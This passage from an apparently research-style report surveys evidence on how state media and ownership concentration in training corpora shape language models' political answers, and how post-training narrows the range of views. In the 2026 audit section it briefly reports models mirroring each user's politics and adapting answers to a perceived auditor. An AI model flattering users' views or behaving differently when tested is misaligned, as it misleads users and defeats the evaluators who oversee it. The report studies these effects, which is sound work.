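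*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the usual goals of post-training lead to left-leaning models. "Inevitable" seems too strong. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while xAI's Grok was on average slightly right of centre, but not by a statistically significant amount. Developers evidently have some control over the result, even if most of their models learn from similar web text.

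Developers may have the most control through their choice of example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that their stances changed early in supervised fine-tuning and very little in preference tuning. Different sets of examples also produced different stances. This fits Ceron's finding that Olmo 3's example answers had the most lopsided political content of the six datasets. However, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers on the court cases and their post-training data.

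*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each training stage may leave a different kind of preference. The researchers asked Olmo 3 to choose things such as a butterfly or a number, then set the same question in 30 everyday situations. They called a preference "deep" if it usually persisted when the situation changed and "shallow" if it didn't.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Questions with a deep preference | Questions with a shallow preference |
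|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Vo and colleagues found that pretraining accounted for most of the deep preferences and that post-training mainly added shallow ones. They didn't test political opinions, but if those work the same way, a survey that asks each question in only one way would exaggerate the role of post-training.

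The evidence is consistent with the view that pretraining teaches a model which arguments, issues and political sides go together, while post-training affects which of these it expresses in its answers, and how firmly. If so, the mix of sources matters, but a change in the mix wouldn't produce an equal change in a chatbot's opinions.

### The missing experiment

None of this research isolates the effect of ownership. Experiments with state-scripted news come closer, but a state has powers over outlets that a newspaper chain lacks. A direct test would require training models from scratch on corpora that differ only in who owns the news outlets.

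Researchers could match each newspaper that a chain has bought with a similar paper in the same region that stayed independent. They would train two models on identical background text, such as encyclopedias, forums and science pages. One model would also train on articles the purchased papers published after the sale, and the other on articles the independent papers published over the same period. A second pair of models would use articles from before the sale instead. If the opinions of that pair differed just as much, the cause would be an existing difference between the papers and not the new owner.

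If the chain cut local reporting, its papers would have fewer articles about council votes. Giving both corpora the same number of council reports would remove that difference from the experiment, even though it may be the owner's main effect. Researchers would therefore need one version of the corpora that keeps each paper's actual output and another that equalises the number of articles on each subject. Comparing the two would show how much of any effect comes from missing coverage and how much from the way the papers write about the same events.

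Researchers would need to train several models on each corpus from different random starting points, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. They would test every model before and after identical post-training. The test should use questions with no single right answer, such as whether a town should allow a new housing estate, and should word each question in many ways and allow open-ended answers. The researchers could then compare which side each model's answers favour and which arguments they include. A loss of variety could matter even if the average position stayed the same.

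The experiment would also have to cover several owners, since results from one chain might reflect only that chain's politics or budget. It should include one training corpus with a realistic share of news and one with a much larger share. If only the second showed an effect, ownership could influence models in principle but would probably matter little in an ordinary corpus. The cost seems manageable for a well-equipped university. Fan and colleagues already trained small models from scratch in their opt-out experiment, and the same approach could work for comparing owners.

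## What does state control of the media show about owners' influence on models?

Research on state media shows that an owner can influence models it has no connection with by publishing large amounts of its own text online. The effect is clearest where one owner dominates the text on a subject in a given language and repeats the same wording. Few private owners are in that position, so this research is better evidence of how an owner could influence a model than of how newspaper chains actually do.

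### Official wording in Chinese training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed state text from web pages to chatbots' answers in six linked studies. Five are about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department supplies newspapers with articles to print.

The first study used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. It searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl.

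The search compared five-word sequences. Two pages that each contain 100 distinct sequences and share 20 of them score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, either between the two pages or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A similar search using a collection of Chinese Wikipedia text of about the same size matched only 0.13% of the corpus.

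Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared passages with the state text, often standard official phrases, rather than reprinting whole articles, and many combined unrelated material. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread rather than how much of the corpus the state wrote.

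Adding up the domains an owner controls can understate that owner's share of a corpus. In China, this method would miss most of the pages that carry the state's wording. A private owner's text can also spread to other websites, as the copies of *New York Times* articles showed.

In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had seen this text, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models could finish it almost exactly.

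The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases, many of which were website disclaimers. The state phrases were no easier to guess. In a sample of the corpus, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one possible ending, compared with 6% of the state openings.

The test is good evidence that the models had seen official wording many times. It can't show how much official text they had seen, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that the state repeats often.

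### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the closest thing to an experiment on media control. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
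- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that didn't resemble the state text

Each version then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to China than those of a version without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, though less so. The table gives paraphrased answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", after training on 64,000 examples.

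| Extra training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid in which party and government are separate |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The pattern wasn't this clear for every question. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the version trained on other state-controlled news gave the most critical answer, noting that candidates needed the government's approval. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

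The comparison between the two kinds of newspaper article is the most relevant to ownership. Both came from state-controlled newspapers, but the scripted articles had a larger effect. The effect therefore depended partly on how the owner used the newspapers. However, the articles were matched roughly, in categories as broad as business and finance, so differences in subject could explain some of the gap.

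One of the journal's anonymous reviewers objected that the experiment didn't resemble commercial training. Real corpora mix official text with neutral and critical material, whereas this small model received almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment imitates commercial training. They add that the state text came last in their model's training, and that later text probably has more effect. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the extra text was just as one-sided, so the objection still applies.

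When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news became smaller. Developers who do most of their post-training in English may therefore remove less of a state's influence in other languages.

### The same question in two languages

In the experiment, training on scripted news affected answers in Chinese most, with some effect in languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. This suggested a test for commercial models. If they had absorbed Chinese state text, their answers about China's government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

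In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine people comparing them couldn't tell which language each answer was originally in. The judges chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

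The researchers then used AI judges to compare four models on a larger set of questions:

| Model | How often the answer in Chinese was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company showed the larger difference, so capability alone doesn't seem to remove the effect. Some models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese.

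DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the questions. This comparison gives some idea of how much a developer can add to the effect of training text. The difference may reflect the company's own choices and Chinese regulation as well as the text DeepSeek-R1 was trained on.

The fifth study repeated the test with 822 questions that users had typed into a chatbot and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. However, the researchers estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the chatbot collection began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests were for help writing something, such as a school essay, so users may pass a model's slant on to other readers.

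### Thirty-seven other countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They chose countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, because a government has more influence over what is written in a language if few people write in it abroad. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language.

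In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The researchers suggest that competition between outlets may explain the critical answers, because readers often prefer negative news.

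The result held with other measures of media freedom. It also mostly held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, although Claude Sonnet was an exception with Chinese. The pattern generally didn't appear for questions about the United States, so the languages of less free countries don't simply make models more positive about everything. Differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, possibly because Claude models avoid judging politicians.

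The evidence is still a correlation across a small number of countries. Only ten of the 37 countries are in the two worst categories for press freedom, and those ten differ from Norway or Denmark in many other ways. Some of their languages have little text on the web, so developers may also have put less work into post-training models in Tajik or Turkmen than in Danish.

### What else could explain the results?

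Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. The main one is that people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state influence. The models would then reflect a difference in public opinion.

Their own experiment gives this explanation some support. The ordinary web pages didn't closely match the state text, but they still made Llama 2's answers about China more favourable. Some of the difference between Chinese and English answers would therefore probably exist even without scripted news. But the state also influences ordinary Chinese web pages, because censors remove critical posts before a crawler can save them. The experiment used only pages that survived, so it can't show how the removed posts would have affected the model's answers.

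The researchers also admit that their two collections capture only some of the state's interventions, and that nobody can compare GPT-4o with an identical model that never saw state media. They argue that state control best explains all six results together. That seems a reasonable explanation for the direction of the effect, since official wording is common in the corpora, models have memorised some of it, and training on it changes a model's answers. But nobody yet knows how much of the difference between languages it explains.

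The commercial models in the main studies were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026. Waight and colleagues report that the results of the second, fourth and sixth studies also held for the newest models then available, and readers can explore the comparisons on a companion website. The third study, the only one that changed a model's training data, still depends on two small Llama models.

### State media in FineWeb

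Many countries besides China have state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media pages from FineWeb and its multilingual version, FineWeb2. They sorted the outlets into two groups using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses who funds, governs and edits each outlet. In the first group, which includes Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, the state controls the editorial line. Independent outlets, such as the BBC, have public money or management but make their own editorial decisions.

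Among the state media pages in English FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The figures are much less dramatic as shares of all English pages, and do not suggest that government propaganda flooded the corpus. The last two columns below are calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

| Crawl | All state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
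|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets supplied only a slightly larger share of English pages in 2025 than in 2013, but less than half of what they supplied in early 2017. The big change is that the independent broadcasters nearly disappeared.

The controlled share rose in two jumps with different causes. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In the later jump, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number while controlled pages changed far less. The controlled share rose from about 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the first of 2024 and 93% by mid-2025.

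Li and colleagues conclude from the page counts that independent broadcasters were opting out, though changes in what Common Crawl chose to collect could also have contributed. The timing fits their conclusion, since the later jump began a few months after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Their conclusion is also consistent with the high blocking rates among accurate, moderate news outlets in general.

In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the government body behind Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from its independent group to its controlled group. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so they count a Voice of America report from 2014 as controlled even though the database would have rated the agency independent until 2025. The reclassification affects about 9 million pages, more than a tenth of the English state media pages in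 the collection.

The reclassification raises the controlled share but doesn't create the upward trend. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

The label "controlled" applies to outlets, and many of their pages have nothing to do with politics, so the figures overstate the amount of political messaging. For example, the collection includes an item about a new album by the Nigerian singer Davido from iol.co.za, a South African news site in the controlled group.

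### Small languages

In some languages, a few state outlets supply a large share of everything on the web. The table gives Li and colleagues' figures for FineWeb2.

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian, in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
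| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Most of the remaining state media pages in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian come from outlets without a rating, so the controlled shares for those languages could be higher. Uyghur has only about 166,000 pages in the corpus, so its 17.8% is fewer than 30,000 pages. One new public archive or a few busy websites could change that share substantially.

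Concentration in a small language isn't always a sign of political control. In Scottish Gaelic and Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, the state media are all editorially independent. Public broadcasters add to the few sources from which a model can learn Gaelic.

The figure for Chinese is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but they looked for state wording on any website, while Li and colleagues counted only pages from the websites of state media outlets. The corpora and definitions also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to doubt that counting domains captures an owner's full reach.

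Even in English, one government can publish far more than another. After removing repeated pages, Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones. They sorted the facts into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained facts only from the Russian side. The outlets also described the same events differently. In one pair of examples, Crimea "rejoined Russia" in the Russian version, while Russia "annexed" it in the Ukrainian one.

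### Retrieval and disputed territories

State media can also affect answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions in which four models had to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked in English and in the languages of the rival claimants, so a question about Crimea came in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

The researchers varied which articles the models could use. In one set-up, the system retrieved articles only from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian outlets. In the other, it searched the state media of all the claimants together. They ran both set-ups with articles in English, which mostly target foreigners, and with articles in the countries' own languages.

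The bias score is based on how often the models' answers match a reference answer from Wikipedia. If they match 90% of the time in the language of the country that controls a territory, but only 45% of the time in the other claimants' languages, the score is (90 − 45) / 45, or 100%.

With English-language articles from one country at a time, the score went above 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the countries' own languages had a smaller effect. The English articles may be more one-sided because governments write them for foreign readers, or the models may be more easily persuaded in English, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

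Searching all the claimants' media together made every model more consistent across languages and less biased, but it also produced the largest drops in agreement with Wikipedia's answers, which served as the reference. Overall, state media lowered this agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Because the reference answers came from Wikipedia, its articles had an advantage, and the drop in "factuality" may partly reflect real disputes about who owns a territory.

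The models were fairly old, and an ordinary search system wouldn't return results from only one government's outlets. The experiment is more relevant to languages where one government's outlets dominate the search results. It also supports the idea that ownership could matter more in retrieval than in pretraining.

### How far does this apply to private owners?

No known study tests private owners in the same way. Waight and colleagues say that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models through the same process, but they studied states because states have the most powerful media institutions. They expect an institution's influence to be strongest under three conditions. The table applies these conditions to the Chinese state and to a typical US newspaper chain.

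| Condition | Chinese state | US newspaper chain |
|---|---|---|
| It produces a large amount of the text on a subject | Yes, on national politics | Sometimes, on local politics |
| It phrases key ideas consistently | Yes | Rarely, except in shared articles |
| It publishes in a language with little other training text and few speakers elsewhere | Partly. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China | No |

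The main obstacle for a private owner may be that its articles have less in common than those of state media, rather than that it supplies too little text. A chain with 40% of the news in an ordinary English corpus would supply about 3.6% of the whole corpus, more than twice the share of Chinese documents that matched state text. But Gentzkow and Shapiro found little shared slant among papers from the same chain. If a chain's papers disagree, or report different council votes, their text doesn't push a model in one direction.

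Private owners sometimes write scripts, as Sinclair did for its news anchors, but a script read on television enters a web corpus only if someone publishes the text. Deduplication would then remove many of the identical copies. Chinese official phrases are harder to remove because they appear inside otherwise different pages. CulturaX had already been deduplicated when the researchers found the 3.1 million matches.

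Waight and colleagues also classified only 5.6% of a sample of about a million articles from 46 Chinese newspapers as scripted. The state's influence also depends on its power to keep other views out of print, including in competing newspapers. A private owner lacks that power. If a US chain stops printing arguments for a new housing estate in all its papers, a rival paper, a campaign group or a resident can still publish them.

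A smaller study in the same paper shows how much other sources can limit an institution's influence. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccines. They were testing whether a model would give the official schedule of the country where people speak that language.

When a country's vaccine recommendation differed from the American one, the models gave the American answer between 51% and 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the local answer if most speakers of the country's language lived there. GPT-4o gave the local answer an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for one with 98%. A health ministry is the main authority on its country's vaccine schedule, yet the models often gave the more common American schedule instead. An English-language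 publisher with many competitors should find it even harder to shape a model's general views.

Local news could be an exception. Although the web has plenty of English text on other subjects, a chain that owns the only paper in a county may supply nearly all the text about the county council, leaving a model little else to learn from about the council's housing policy, for example. The owner could influence the model's answers just by leaving out one side of the argument, without giving the paper a script. Private owners who dominate the media in a small language could have similar influence over more subjects.

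A government can influence a media outlet it doesn't own, so counting only state-owned websites would understate its reach. State Media Monitor has a category for such outlets, "captured private", which Li and colleagues include in the controlled group.

Governments want people to read their message, so state outlets are often free and open to crawlers. Most private owners have a commercial incentive to restrict access through paywalls, opt-outs and licence fees. These restrictions reduce private publishers' influence on models that train on the open web, and leave state outlets with a larger share of the remaining news.

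The proposed experiment with chain-owned and independent papers could borrow an idea from the Llama study. Researchers could train one version of a model on articles that a chain's headquarters supplied to all its papers, and another on articles by those papers' own reporters, matched by subject and date. A difference between the two versions would show the effect of central control within a chain.

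## Do models express a narrower range of views than their sources?

Models usually express a narrower range of views than their sources. Chatbots make fewer distinct claims about a topic than web search results do, and they tend to repeat common opinions and leave out rarer ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In Olmo 3, most of the narrowing happened in post-training, after the model had learned from the corpus. Media ownership therefore can't explain most of the narrowing in that model, though it could affect which views a model learns from the corpus.

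### Lean and range

If researchers ask two models ten times each whether a town should allow a new housing estate, each model's lean is its average answer and its range is how much its answers vary.

| Answer | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | +2 | 0 times | 6 times |
| Support | +1 | 10 times | 0 times |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 times | 2 times |
| Oppose | −1 | 0 times | 2 times |
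| Average score | | +1 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | | 0 | 1.3 |

The models have the same lean, but only Model B ever gives the objectors' view. Many audits would miss this difference. For example, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) turned each model's answers to 38 German voting-advice statements into a single left-right position.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured both the default political positions of models and the range of views they express. They had models write essays on the statements of the Political Compass Test, first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles. Another AI model rated the essays, and the researchers calculated how much of the political map each model's essays covered. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-5 mini had almost the same default position, well to the left and socially liberal, but Gemini covered 29.0% of the map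 and GPT-5 mini covered 62.5%.

The quiz is a poor measure of opinion, and these figures show what a model will write when someone asks it to play an extremist. A user who asks a question without assigning a role gets the model's default position, however wide the range of positions it can take when given one.

Range can also appear within a single answer. A chatbot that always returns the same summary of both sides shows no variation between answers, yet every reader sees both sides. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two measures for such answers: coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. If residents have ten arguments about the estate and a model lists five arguments, four of which are theirs, its coverage is 40% and its validity 80%. Adding five arguments that nobody holds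 would make the list look more diverse, but it would leave coverage at 40% and lower validity to 40%.

A neutral answer doesn't necessarily cover a wide range of views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026).

### Comparisons with public opinion

In the best-known early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

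Their score measures how far probability would have to move along the scale of options to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options. If a model is certain of the first option, its probability has to move an average of one step out of a possible three, which gives a score of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model can score well by guessing at random, because its answers are then spread evenly and the probability has to move an average of only half a step, which gives a score of 0.83.

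This makes it harder to interpret one of the study's main findings, that base models matched public opinion more closely than models trained on human feedback did. Ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two base models, scored higher than the larger one for every political and income group, but this may simply be because it spread probability more evenly across the answer choices.

The probabilities the models gave each answer are clearer evidence of narrowing. The most heavily trained OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within either group. For example, it put over 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. OpenAI replaced these models long ago, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

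### Distinct claims compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison between models and sources. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They used software to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and group the claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 Google results per topic.

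They measured variety as an effective number of claims, calculated from the share *p* of each distinct claim:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

This measure works like the effective number of sources but gives rare items more weight. If one of four claims accounts for 85% of the total and the other three for 5% each, the result is 1.8.

| Text | Average effective number of claims per topic |
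|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search results | 3,110 |

Web search results were at least 18.7% more varied than the best model's claims. The gap has been shrinking, because newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more.

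A page full of dates and names would raise the count of claims without adding a viewpoint. The comparison is also between one model and dozens of websites. Someone who reads only the first search result may see less variety than someone who reads a chatbot's answer.

### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

If every chatbot gives much the same answer, switching between them doesn't help a user find other views. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

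Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Randomly paired answers to different requests scored much lower than this, between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of this gap arises because any two answers to the same request share a subject and format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They reanalysed many of the original answers and found that even pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and about 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

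Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the original study did not compare the models with people. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the original time metaphors they analysed, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have been faithfully copying a narrow human habit. Schaeffer's team tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

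In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models to judge the sentiment towards each politician. All seven tended to rate a sentence more positively when it named a left-wing or centrist politician, and more negatively when it named one on the right or far right.

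Models differ more on some tasks than on others. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found that news summaries by Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT were mostly neutral and differed only slightly in political lean. But when the models labelled news articles as left, centre or right, most pairs of models made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen and DeepSeek were the most alike.

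### Political answers in 2026

Leading chatbots differ most in when they will take a side and for which users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated users revealed their politics through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Four of the systems handled abortion very differently.

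| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Took positions close to each user's own |
| Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |
| Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else |
| Grok | Moved towards conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers |

Pooling GPT's answers would therefore make them look diverse, even though each user mostly saw their own view repeated. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits can trigger the same behaviour, because models adapt to the person who seems to be testing them.

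Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who asked. A narrow range of views is easier to defend on these topics because the evidence for climate change and the moral case against Nazism are settled.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who had a stake in real policies. They collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations and asked models how the proposals should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a human comment. The models were also less specific than people and drew less on evidence and personal experience.

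The 18% to 30% figure is closer to a measure of validity than of coverage. Models often raised points that commenters hadn't, which doesn't in itself make their range narrow. The differences between groups are more revealing. Most models agreed most often with the government (in one case with 68% of its claims) and least often with labour unions (in one case with 26%). Asking models to adopt different personas didn't remove this skew.

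### How much of the narrowing comes from the sources?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared Olmo 3's base model with its post-trained versions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the diversity left after each post-training stage as a percentage of the base model's.

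| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Trained to answer directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Not used | Not used | 93% |

All the versions had the same pretraining, so the news in the corpus can't be why the first two lost about two thirds of their diversity. The example answers are a more likely cause. Two other AI models wrote those for the reasoning version, which lost most of its diversity as it learned to imitate them. The other version learned from a broader set of examples. Developers who use the same few models to write examples could also make their own models more alike, although Jiang and colleagues leave open why models are similar.

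The reinforcement learning in this study mostly rewarded things a computer can check, such as correct maths and working code, so its small effect doesn't show that training on people's preferences would be harmless.

Some of the lost diversity was also worthless, since a model becomes less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes on tasks with right answers. On a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78% of its diversity in meaning, but its answers still contradicted each other fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or just inconsistency. Their measure would also count 16 similar summaries of both sides as a loss of diversity.

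The sources still matter despite these results. Suppose concentrated ownership removed a fifth of the variety from a corpus and post-training kept 34% of what remained. If the losses multiply, which is an untested assumption, the final model would have 27% of the original variety instead of 34%. Post-training would account for most of the loss.

Sources have a more visible effect when models use retrieval. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval added more variety for countries whose search results were more varied. The correlation was 0.73 across 12 countries and a group of general topics. If opt-outs or shared ownership make the available pages more alike, answers that draw on those pages will probably also be more alike.

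### Why training favours the commonest view

Pretraining makes the commonest view the likeliest one, but it doesn't teach a model to ignore the others. Suppose 70% of the passages in a corpus that take a side support the housing estate and 30% oppose it. If the model gives support a probability of *q*, its average prediction error is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so an ideal base model would support the estate in 70% of its answers. The way a system chooses its words can exaggerate the majority. If it always chooses the most likely continuation, it will support the estate every time. Developers often use a milder method, a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely when it is below 1. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which would raise the 70% to 80% if the choice came down to a single word.

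Preference tuning can have a much stronger effect. If 70% of people prefer an answer that supports the estate to one that opposes it, a standard formula for reward models makes its score ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than the other's. Training then raises the model's average score while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the usual mathematical model, the final odds are

starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

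where a smaller β allows a bigger change.

| Version of the model | Share of answers that support the estate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 70% |
| After preference tuning, β = 1 | 84% |
| After preference tuning, β = 0.2 | 99% |

The corpus and the people who judged the answers were both split 70 to 30, but the final model almost never opposes the estate. Real training is messier, though earlier research that Karouzos and colleagues cite also found that a single reward can let the majority's preference take over almost completely. If people preferred answers that gave both sides, the model would instead repeat a balanced summary, much as Tam's small Llama model did after post-training.

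Jiang and colleagues tested real reward models for this problem. They had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop is statistical, because correlations usually fall when researchers keep only answers with similar ratings. Still, if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training with it will push the chatbot towards that answer.

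### Product advice and published reviews

An assistant could narrow product advice in the same way. Suppose 20 review sites each choose a best vacuum cleaner. Eight (40%) choose model A, five choose B, four choose C and three choose D, so the effective number of picks, calculated from the HHI, is 3.5. If an assistant recommends A in 90% of conversations and B in the other 10%, its effective number is only 1.2.

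To judge whether that is bad advice, researchers would need to compare the picks with test results and other reviews. They should also group the sites by owner, because one company's sites might account for several of A's eight recommendations.

Book reviews offer some indirect evidence about how models handle opinions on products. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared reviews of 100 books from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, with reviews of the same books written by five models. The Goodreads reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so chatbots couldn't have written them. The researchers grouped sentences that made similar points and checked how often each point appeared in each set of reviews.

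With suitable prompts, some models covered nearly the full range of points. But they mentioned the rarer points less often than human readers did, so the balance of opinion still differed. Although taste matters more in reviews of books than of vacuum cleaners, models that treat product reviews similarly could leave out a fault that only a few owners have noticed. That fault may matter more to a buyer than another mention of strong suction.

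## Which remedies would widen the range, and at what cost?

The most promising remedies are cheap ones that developers could adopt themselves, such as recording where each document came from and training models to present more of the arguments they have learned. Nobody seems to have shown that any remedy widens the range of views in a finished model. Reweighting can correct the proportions of a corpus but can't restore reports that publishers have withheld. Developers can get those only by overriding the publishers' refusal or reaching an agreement with them, which usually means paying.

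### Training for balanced answers

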